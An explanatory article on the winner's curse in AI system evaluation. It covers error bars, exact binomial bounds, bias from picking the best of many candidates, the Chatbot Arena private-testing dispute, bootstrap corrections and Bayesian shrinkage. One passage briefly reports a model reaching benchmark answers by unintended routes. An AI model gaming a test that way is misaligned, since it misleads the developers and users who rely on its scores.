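# Shrinkage and Held-Out Tests for AI Systems Chosen by Their Evaluation Scores

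## What does it mean to choose an AI system by its test results?

Developers of AI systems usually build many versions, run each through a set of tests, and release one that did well. They often also use the same scores as evidence that the released system is capable or safe. This is riskier than it looks, because every test score contains some luck. The version with the best score is more likely than the others to have had good luck, so its score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this tendency the winner's curse, and they have two main remedies for it. Shrinkage moves a surprising score part of the way back toward the value expected beforehand. A held-out test measures the chosen system again, on cases that played no part in building or choosing it.

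A candidate is a complete system that could go into service. It consists of a model, or a checkpoint of a model (a copy saved partway through training), together with its prompt, tools, settings and safeguards, so changing the prompt makes a different candidate. A candidate's failure rate is the true share of cases, out of a stated population, in which it behaves unacceptably. A selection test is a test whose results help to choose among candidates.

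A hypothetical developer has 20 candidate chatbots and tests each on 500 harmful requests, drawn independently from a large population of such requests. A candidate fails a request when it complies. On average, the candidates fail 10 of the 500 requests, or 2%. The best one fails 4, or 0.8%. The developer wants to certify the best candidate, which means stating, based on evidence, that it meets a safety requirement fixed in advance. Here the requirement is a failure rate below 2%, with 95% confidence.

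### A test is a sample

Nobody can put every possible harmful request to a chatbot, so the developer can only estimate the true failure rate from 500 requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, built a statistical treatment of language model testing on this idea. He assumes that the questions in a test come at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and that the goal is to estimate the average score over that population.

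NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider range of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because they also reflect the luck of which questions ended up in the test. A safety requirement has to concern performance across the wider range, because users will not limit themselves to the developer's 500 requests.

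How far off is the estimate likely to be? Treat each request as a coin that comes up "failure" with probability *p*, the true failure rate. The variance of one such coin is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent requests divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

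For a candidate whose true failure rate is 2%, tested on 500 requests, this comes to 0.63 percentage points. Such a candidate should fail 10 times, give or take about three, so 7 or 13 failures would not be surprising. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many requests.

Some of this luck comes from which requests the developer happened to draw, and some comes from the model, which usually picks its words partly at random and can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Asking each question several times reduces only the second kind of luck. In a worked example of Miller's, with pass/fail scores and questions spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library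 for comparing test results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, but in real test sets they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce families of similar prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails on one prompt in a family will probably fail on the others. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the standard error was three times the naive one after accounting for this grouping. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a rule of thumb for the loss of information. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each family, a test provides only about 29% of the information that the same number of independent requests would, so 500 requests would be equivalent to roughly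 147 independent ones.

Kaur also shows how the count can be misleading. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response from Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt. We can use this figure to estimate how many prompts can draw a harmful response, but not to calculate the share of individual responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. The invented developer avoids both difficulties because its requests are independent and it collects one response to each.

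### From an estimate to an upper bound

To certify a candidate, the developer needs an upper bound on its failure rate as well as a best estimate. If the method's assumptions hold, the true rate exceeds this bound only with a small stated probability. The usual shortcut adds a multiple of the standard error to the estimate (1.645 standard errors for a one-sided 95% bound), and calculates the standard error from the observed rate because the true rate is unknown. For 4 failures in 500, this gives a bound of 1.46%.

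The shortcut works badly when failures are rare. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the true rate, and counted how often the interval contained it. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the shortcut for large samples.) With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The shortcut does worse when a candidate never fails. If it refuses all 500 times, the observed failure rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the shortcut gives an upper bound of zero, even though 500 refusals don't prove that the candidate will always refuse.

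An older method, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids this by working directly with the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of failures in *n* independent trials. Start at the observed rate of 0.8% and imagine worse and worse candidates. How often would each of them show 4 failures or fewer, by luck? A candidate with a true rate of 1% would do it 44% of the time, so 1% is entirely compatible with the result. At 1.5% the chance drops to 13%. At 1.82% it reaches 5%, and the search stops there. In symbols, for *k* failures in *n* requests, the 95% upper bound is the value *p*<sub>U</sub> that solves

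$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Here, "exact" means that the bound's lowest probability of covering the true value, across all possible true values, equals the stated confidence (Scholz, 2007). So if a developer draws a fresh test for one fixed candidate, a 95% upper bound has at most a 5% chance of falling below the candidate's true rate, however good or bad the candidate is.

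The two methods can disagree about whether a candidate passes. These are the 95% upper bounds for several results on 500 requests:

| Failures in 500 | Observed rate | Standard-error shortcut | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.00% | 0.60% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.46% | 1.82% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.73% | 2.09% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.03% | 3.37% |

A candidate with 5 failures would meet the 2% requirement under the shortcut but not under the exact method, which allows at most 4 failures.

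Bowyer and colleagues regard the exact Clopper–Pearson interval as too wide in practice. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's method, an approximation that behaves much better than the shortcut. For 4 failures in 500, the choice hardly matters, since Wilson's one-sided bound is 1.77%. Clopper–Pearson seems the better default for a safety claim because it errs on the side of caution.

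Sample size matters far more than the choice between these methods. *Confidence intervals*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, works through a case of 4 defective items in a sample of 20, where the upper limit on the defect rate is 40%. With 4 defective items in a sample of 500, the upper limit would be much lower.

When a candidate has no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − *p*<sub>U</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. This is the "rule of three" used in drug safety, where researchers running small trials often find no case of the side effect they are looking for. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for that setting and warn against calling a treatment harmless because it did not harm a handful of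 patients.

The same rule applies to harmful requests. Kaur calculates that no failures in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test called AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, and that a bound of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. By the same formula, the invented developer's 2% requirement would take 149. A much lower bound would need a much larger test, because a system that fails once in a thousand requests would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

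The winning candidate had 4 failures, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.82%. Taken alone, that result seems to meet the requirement. A candidate whose true failure rate was exactly 2% would have 4 or fewer failures only 2.8% of the time.

### Where developers choose by score

It was one of 20. A developer can easily end up with a pool of that size, because building an AI system involves many points at which they can look at scores and keep the better option.

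The choice of checkpoint is the most visible of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and performance document released with the model in February, describes tests on several "snapshots" taken during training. Some had undergone broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards and harmlessness training. Anthropic also tested the final release candidate. Some snapshots were strong on chemical, biological and nuclear questions, and others on hacking or autonomous work.

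The card shows that test results exist for several versions of a model before the developer has settled on the final one. Anthropic presents this testing as a way to follow how dangerous capabilities develop during training, and the card does not describe choosing the snapshot that looks safest. Anthropic continued the practice with Claude Sonnet 5. Its June *System Card* (2026) reports automated chemical and biological tests on multiple snapshots and gives the highest score that any of them reached on each test. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company also ran safety evaluations throughout training and gave outside testers an early snapshot.

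Whether a system looks more or less dangerous than it is depends on which result is chosen. When Anthropic reports the highest score on a test of dangerous capability, luck makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which the company intends as a precaution. A developer who keeps the candidate with the fewest harmful responses makes the opposite error, and the product looks safer than it is.

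Developers can also choose a prompt by its test results. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures how large a problem a model can handle before it makes its first mistake. For one mid-sized open model, this size ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the prompt. For safety-critical uses, the paper recommends trying several prompts and taking the lowest value, but a developer tuning a product would naturally keep the wording that gave 43.

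A model that acts as an agent also needs software that gives it tools, manages its memory and decides how many copies of it work together. Each arrangement is a separate candidate, and a published score may be the highest of several, as a correction to the Opus 4.6 card shows. In March 2026 Anthropic slightly lowered the model's top single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73%, after improved checks found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring of the single-agent configurations.

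Developers make similar decisions about settings. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson method to harmful outputs at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The test found no harmful outputs at one temperature and four at the other. Many products also include a filter that blocks requests whose risk score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests and more innocent ones, and a developer will usually try several thresholds before choosing one.

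Random seeds are the clearest example of how luck affects a choice made by score. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds produce slightly different models, so the better score reflects some luck and possibly a better model. When the same model is tested twice with different seeds, any difference between the scores is luck.

The developer makes the last choice after all the testing, when it decides which results to publish. A reader who sees one score may be unable to tell how many others there were. Published scores also often lack error bars. For one kind of attack, xAI's table of responses to harmful requests lists violation rates of 0.01 for Grok 4.20 working as a single agent and 0.02 for its multi-agent version. The table gives no margin of error for these rates, and because they are rounded, they could be almost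 equal.

These choices don't involve training a model on the test, which is a separate problem. The number of candidates grows quickly, since five checkpoints, two prompts and two filter thresholds already make 20.

The invented developer calculated its bound of 1.82% from only two numbers, 4 failures and 500 requests, and ignored the other 19 candidates. But "95% confidence" is a claim about a procedure. ASTM's *E2334* (2018), an industrial standard on sampling, defines confidence as the share of cases in which the interval would cover the true value over a long series of random samples taken under identical conditions. The exact method assumes that one candidate is fixed beforehand and tested repeatedly. The developer instead tested 20 candidates and picked the one with the fewest failures, so the bound may not hold for that candidate.

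## How much does picking the best score exaggerate it?

Suppose all 20 of the developer's candidates truly fail 2% of harmful requests. None meets the requirement of a rate below 2%, but each has a 2.8% chance of failing 4 times or fewer and passing by luck. The chance that none of the 20 passes is 0.972^20, or about 57%. In the other 43% of cases at least one passes, and the developer will choose a passing candidate because it picks the one with the fewest failures. The procedure therefore certifies an unsafe system 43% of the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time.

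This is the worst case for 20 independent tests. If every candidate truly failed 2.5% of requests, the chance of a false certification (certifying a system that does not meet the requirement) would be about 9%, because a candidate with that failure rate rarely has as few as 4 failures. If some candidates have true failure rates below 2%, the winner will often be one of them. But the developer doesn't know the true rates, and a 95% guarantee has to hold whatever they are.

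### The size of the error

The same luck inflates the winning score. To calculate by how much, it helps to count refusals instead of failures, so that a higher score is better. Suppose that *k* candidates all have the same true score μ, and that each observed score misses it by a random error with standard error σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal bell curve, candidate *i* scores μ + σ*Z*<sub>i</sub>, where *Z*<sub>i</sub> is a random number from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score is μ plus σ times the largest *Z*. On average, then, the winning score is too high by

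$$\sigma\,c_k,\qquad c_k=E\left[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)\right]$$

The constant *c*<sub>k</sub> depends only on the number of candidates. A single *Z* falls below a value *z* with probability Φ(*z*), so all *k* of them fall below it with probability Φ(*z*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest *Z*, and averaging *z* over that density gives

$$c_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

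where φ is the density of the bell curve. With one candidate the constant is zero, since there is nothing to choose between. With two it is 1/√π, or 0.56. Larger pools need a computer.

For the invented developer, σ is 0.63 percentage points. The table compares the normal-distribution formula with an exact binomial calculation, again assuming that every candidate truly fails 2% of requests.

| Candidates | Constant | Exaggeration, normal formula | Exaggeration, exact | Chance that at least one has 4 failures or fewer |
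|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.73 points | 0.70 points | 13% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.17 points | 1.07 points | 43% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.57 points | 1.37 points | 94% |

The exact figures are a little smaller because a candidate's failure count cannot go below zero, which limits how far good luck can lower it.

So the best of 20 identical candidates should have a failure rate of about 0.93%, or between 4 and 5 failures. The developer's winner had 4, which is close to what luck alone would produce, so it is weak evidence that the winner is better than the rest of the pool.

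Going from 20 to 100 candidates adds only about 0.6 standard errors to the exaggeration, but it raises the chance of a false certification from 43% to 94%, because one lucky candidate is enough to cause one. A longer test shrinks the standard error, and the exaggeration shrinks in proportion.

### Why unbiased scores give a biased winner

Each of the 20 tests gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that it would be right on average if the developer repeated the test many times. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average even when every estimate is unbiased. Anyone who relies on it should therefore expect to be disappointed.

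The bias comes from taking a maximum. When a candidate has good luck, it can take the lead and bring its error along with it. When the same candidate has bad luck, it drops out of contention and its error never reaches the developer. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the result for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen people, from a rule about convex functions called Jensen's inequality:

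$$E[\max(\hat\mu_1,\hat\mu_2)]\ \ge\ \max(\mu_1,\mu_2)$$

Here μ̂ is an estimate and μ is the true value. This holds for any error distribution, and only the constants in the table depend on the errors being normal.

Berman and colleagues also separate two errors that are easy to confuse. The winning score can overstate the true performance of the winner or of the best candidate in the pool. If the winner has an observed failure rate of 0.8% and a true rate of 1.9%, while the best candidate's true rate is 1.5%, the winning score understates the winner's true failure rate by 1.1 points and the best candidate's by 0.7 points. The 0.4-point difference is the regret, the amount lost by choosing the wrong candidate. A safety claim concerns the system that goes into service, so the developer needs to correct the 1.1-point error.

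The candidate with the best score is still the best choice if the tests are equally precise and the developer knows nothing else about the candidates. But its score probably exaggerates how well it performs.

### Real differences and shared questions

Twenty equally good candidates are the worst case for exaggeration. When one candidate is much better than the others, it wins with or without luck, and its score is about right. Smith and Winkler simulated three options, with errors of one standard deviation, and moved their true values further and further apart. Their published figures were wrong because of a programming error, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give new ones:

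| Gap between true values, in standard errors | Average exaggeration, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported 0.22 for a gap of one standard error, less than half the corrected figure, so the exaggeration shrinks more slowly with wider gaps than the original figure suggested. In the invented developer's test, candidates with true failure rates of 1.4%, 2% and 2.6% are about one standard error apart. They would differ a good deal in practice but still be close enough for luck to affect which one scores best.

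Shared questions also reduce the exaggeration. The invented developer draws 500 new requests for each candidate, but most developers give every candidate the same test. If that test happens to be easy, all the scores go up together, and this shared luck doesn't affect who wins. Suppose that the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ. Each error then splits into a shared part and a part of the candidate's own. Only the second part affects the choice, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), so the exaggeration becomes

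$$\sigma\,c_k\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With 20 equally good candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the normal formula gives an exaggeration of 0.83 points instead of 1.17. The winner's score still includes the shared luck, which averages to zero over many tests. But any single test may be easy, so using the same questions replaces some of the bias with ordinary uncertainty. It is a good way to find the best candidate, but it gives less support to the claim that the best candidate is safe.

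### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how much these quantities matter in practice. Users of the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates skill from wins and losses. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard.

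Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, also tried the practice. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the site that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both finalists for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

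The identical copies are the cleaner experiment, because only luck can separate their scores. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and a gap of 17 between two identical models is ordinary. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, said in its rebuttal that the two results agree within the expected noise. They do, but a company exploits noise of this size when it keeps the higher score. The best score among 27 equally good candidates would be, on average, about 2.0 standard errors too high, or about 21 points with margins this wide.

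The second experiment is harder to interpret because the higher-scoring version may really have been better. The paper's simulations have the same problem. Their versions differ in true skill, so part of the simulated gain is a real improvement that customers would also get if the company released that version. The paper also gives two sizes for the gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation the simulation assumes, and that this amount was arbitrary.

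Arena's own estimate is much lower, a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The normal formula gives a similar figure of about 14 points, because the standard error with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents is about 6 points and the constant for 50 equally good candidates is 2.25. Arena adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in. This is right as long as voting continues after the choice, because the new votes played no part in it. Once there are as many new votes as old ones, the exaggeration has fallen by about half. Arena said that when a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

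The two sides also disagree about whether all companies knew that they could test privately. They disagree less about the statistics than it seems. A company can gain 10 to 20 points by luck while there are few votes, which is enough to pass several rivals, but it loses most of that gain if voting continues. A fixed test has no new votes to reduce the gain from luck.

### Estimating the exaggeration from the scores themselves

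The formula σ*c*<sub>k</sub> assumes that the candidates are equal, which real candidates aren't. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) offers a method called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report) that uses the test results themselves to assess how much luck contributed to the winner's result. ("SOTA" stands for state of the art.) RULER needs a table of every model's result on every task, but it doesn't require running the models again.

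RULER uses the bootstrap, a standard technique that treats the available tasks as a stand-in for the population they came from. Drawing tasks at random from the table simulates a new test. Unlike in a real new test, the "true" scores are known, because they are the scores on the full table. Comparing the winner's score on each simulated test with its full-table score shows how much the simulated test exaggerates it.

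SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems, makes a good example. A snapshot from February 2026 covers 173 systems, and the two tied leaders solved 79.2% of the problems. RULER proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep the results of all 173 systems on each task drawn.
2. Rank the systems by their scores on these 268 tasks.
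3. Take the winner of this small test and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a test with 268 tasks is noisier than one with 500.
6. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

In symbols, with *N* tasks in the full test, *m* tasks in each small test and *B* repetitions, the adjustment for first place is

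$$\hat b=\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(s_b(w_b)-s(w_b)\right)$$

where *w*<sub>b</sub> is the winner of small test *b*, *s*<sub>b</sub> is a score on that small test and *s* is a score on the full one. The same steps for second place, third place and so on give an adjustment for every position. Keeping the results of all the systems together in step 1 preserves the effect of shared questions, so the method needs no separate estimate of ρ.

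This method is called the *m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap because it draws *m* tasks each time, fewer than the *N* in the full test. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. When several systems are almost equally good, it treats the gaps between their observed scores as real, although luck produced most of them. The leader then wins too often, and the bootstrap underestimates how much luck contributed to its score. A smaller test has more noise, so small gaps matter less and near-ties behave more like ties. Step 5 then scales the answer back to the full test.

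Xu and colleagues set *m* to *N* to the power of 0.9, which gives the 268, but theory does not settle how much smaller than *N* it should be. With very small tests, even real gaps disappear and the method overcorrects. When Xu and colleagues tried powers from 0.4 to 0.9, the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 1.91 points down to 1.12. Of these powers, 0.9 gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks they examined, so the published figures are at the low end.

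The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points. Because two systems are tied, RULER averages the adjustments for first and second place and subtracts 0.90 points from each, leaving both at 78.3%. If all 173 candidates were equally good, the simple formula would give an exaggeration of nearly 5 points. It multiplies the standard error, which is 1.8 points for a system that solves 79.2% of 500 tasks, by a constant of about 2.7 for 173 candidates. The adjustment is smaller because most of the systems were too far behind to win by luck and all of them attempted the same tasks.

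An error of 0.9 points is often larger than the margin by which a new system takes the lead. During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, with a median rise of 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 rises were smaller than 0.9. The lead is also insecure in the small tests. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place system in 26.4%. RULER puts 13 systems in a leading group whose order the test cannot determine.

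Across the 14 benchmarks the adjustment for the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was more than 1 point on seven of them. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjustment (points) | Models in leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
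| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 | 5 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.90 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, software problems | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench, prompts from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The two largest adjustments are for the two tests with only 50 tasks. The number of models matters less than one might expect. The airline test compares only 7 models, but its adjustment is more than three times that of SWE-bench Verified, which compares 173. The telecom test has a small adjustment even though it has only 114 tasks, because one model is clearly ahead and a score near 100% varies little by chance.

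### Does the adjustment work?

Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half at random 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then retested the chosen models on the other. If the adjustment is right, the adjusted scores from the first half should match the scores from the second on average. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before adjustment and 0.73 after. Both errors are larger than they would be for a full benchmark, because halving the number of tasks makes the exaggeration about 1.4 times as large.

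The results behind this average vary widely. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, so the winner's score was still far too high. On the airline test, RULER subtracted too much and left the winner's score 1.59 points too low. On two benchmarks, the telecom test and LiveBench's combined score, the adjustment made the error larger. Both have a clear leader whose score needed almost no correction.

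RULER's adjustment can subtract too much when one model is clearly better. Xu and colleagues first simulated two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time, and the winning score was 1.23 points too high on average, which RULER cut to 0.22. When they changed the true scores to 50% and 60%, the better model won almost every time and the exaggeration was less than 0.01 points, but RULER still subtracted 0.18. Berman and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared several correction methods on simulated A/B tests. No method was best in every case, and the uncorrected score did best when the differences between options were large.

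The half-split check is convincing because the second half records whether the chosen model solved each task. Splitting the data is not enough if the second score is also a prediction. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied programs that assign refugees to locations where they are likely to find work. Researchers often estimate the benefit of such a program with a statistical model of who would find work where. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The model-based estimates still showed employment gains of about 60%, and splitting the sample did not prevent this. An AI developer would face the same problem if it chose a candidate by its predicted failure rate and then reported another prediction as the result.

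A second check on RULER used artificial benchmarks that imitated SWE-bench Verified and whose true scores the researchers had set. RULER reduced the winner's average error from 1.41 points to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary bootstrap and 1.10 for a simple form of shrinkage, the method the next section explains. But the typical size of the error on a single benchmark (its root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. RULER removes most of the error that selection adds on average, but not the error from ordinary luck in a particular test.

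### What the adjustment leaves out

RULER's adjustment depends on leaderboard rank, so whichever model comes first loses the same number of points, even if it won despite bad luck. That makes sense for a reader who wants to know how far to trust top scores in general, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to vouch for one system.

The method also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. When Xu and colleagues allowed for related tasks, the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. On the telecom test, where the tasks fall into three kinds of customer problem, it rose from 0.18 to 1.05. Three groups are too few for a reliable estimate, but an increase this large suggests that assuming independence could make the adjustment too small for safety tests, whose prompts often come from a few templates.

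RULER assumes a fixed pool of models and needs the results of every model in it. If a company tests 27 versions and publishes one, an outsider who applies RULER to the public leaderboard will correct for the models listed there but not for the 26 unpublished ones. The company could make the right correction itself if it kept all its results.

The method also does not cover tuning. If a developer studies a system's failures on a benchmark and adjusts the system until they go away, its score on those tasks rises in a way that resampling the same tasks cannot detect. Detecting it requires fresh cases, which held-out tests provide. Training data that contain the test answers cause a similar problem.

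RULER adjusts a score but does not provide an upper bound. If the invented developer's candidates were equally good, the average correction would raise the winner's failure rate by 1.07 points, from 0.8% to 1.87%. This estimate is less biased, but certification also needs a margin of error, and 1.87% is only 0.13 points below the limit.

*Inference on Winners* (2024), by the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, constructs confidence intervals for the true value of whichever option scored best. One of its methods, the conditional one, produces intervals that cover the true value in 95% of the repetitions of the test in which that same option wins. These intervals can be very wide when the top scores are close.

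The same economists therefore developed a hybrid method. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), it first builds simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once. It then corrects for the choice of winner, assuming that those intervals contain the true values. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes the resulting guarantee as weaker, because the hybrid interval covers the truth at the stated rate over all repetitions of the test but no longer for each possible winner separately. Berman and colleagues found the hybrid interval stable but wider than necessary in their simulations.

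RULER requires less of the data and gives a simple correction that suits a public leaderboard. For a safety certificate, even a conservative interval is more useful. The simplest version uses only the first step of the hybrid and divides the permitted 5% error equally among the 20 candidates, giving each a 99.75% bound. With 4 failures in 500 requests, the winner's upper bound rises from 1.82% to 2.69%, and the developer can no longer certify it.

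## How does Bayesian shrinkage calculate the discount?

The 2.69% bound has to hold whatever the candidates' true failure rates are, so it doesn't take into account which rates are likely. The developer usually knows something about this from the 19 other results in the same pool, and often from results for earlier versions. An observed rate of 0.8% is mostly luck if systems like these nearly always fail between 1.5% and 2.5% of the time, but it is probably mostly real if their failure rates range from almost zero to 5%.

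Bayesian shrinkage starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible the developer considers each possible failure rate before taking the candidate's results into account. It then combines the prior with those results to get the posterior, the updated distribution.

### How much weight a score deserves

Suppose the candidates' true failure rates follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation τ. Each observed rate *x* equals the candidate's true rate θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each possible θ by the probability of seeing *x* if that θ were true, which gives

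$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, is where the derivative of the exponent is zero. Solving for θ gives the posterior mean:

$$E[\theta\mid x]=(1-w)\,m+w\,x,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Observed scores vary because the candidates differ (τ²) and because tests are noisy (σ²). The weight *w* is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. The developer keeps that share of the gap between the score and the prior mean, and treats the rest as luck.

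In the invented example, σ is 0.63 percentage points and the winner is 1.2 points better than the pool average. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the weight is 0.72 and the winner's estimated true rate is 1.14%. If their standard deviation is 0.44 points, the weight is 0.33 and the estimate is 1.60%.

### A prior as a number of earlier tests

The beta distribution describes a low failure rate *p* better than a bell curve does, because it stays between 0 and 1, whereas part of the bell curve lies below zero. Its density is proportional to *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where *a* and *b* set its position and width. The probability of *k* failures in *n* requests is proportional to *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a*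 and *b* + *n* − *k* in place of *b*.

The prior therefore acts like *a* failures in *n*<sub>0</sub> = *a* + *b* earlier tests. The posterior mean is

$$\frac{a+k}{n_0+n}=\frac{n_0}{n_0+n}\,m+\frac{n}{n_0+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

This is also a weighted average. The weight on the observed rate, *n*/(*n*<sub>0</sub> + *n*), equals the weight in the normal formula when τ² and σ² are set to their values under the beta prior.

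Here is the calculation for the winner's 4 failures in 500 requests, under two priors that both have a mean of 2%:

| | Prior worth 200 tests | Prior worth 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the prior | 4 in 200 | 20 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of true rates | 0.99 points | 0.44 points |
| Failures after adding the winner's results | 8 in 700 | 24 in 1,500 |
| Weight on the observed rate | 71% | 33% |
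| Posterior mean | 1.14% | 1.60% |
| 95% upper bound | 1.87% | 2.17% |
| Probability that the true rate is above 2% | 3.1% | 11% |

The upper bound is the value with 5% of the posterior above it. The developer can certify the winner under the first prior but not under the second, although the test results are the same. The bound crosses 2% when the prior is worth somewhere between 350 and 400 tests.

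The 200 in "worth 200 tests" measures how alike the candidates are, not how many tests anyone ran. A developer that has run a million tests on earlier systems, and found that their failure rates differ widely, should still use a prior worth only a few tests, because the average of a varied group is a poor predictor of any one member's rate.

The lighter prior raises the winner's estimate from 0.8% to 1.14%, but the upper bound stays close to the uncorrected 1.82%. The prior pulls the estimate up, but it also adds information, which narrows the margin above the estimate. Under this prior, more than half of the candidates have true rates below 2%.

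A flat prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. It gives an upper bound of 1.82%, so it doesn't protect against the winner's curse, even though it may look neutral. Under a flat prior, candidates would differ so much that luck would rarely decide which one came first.

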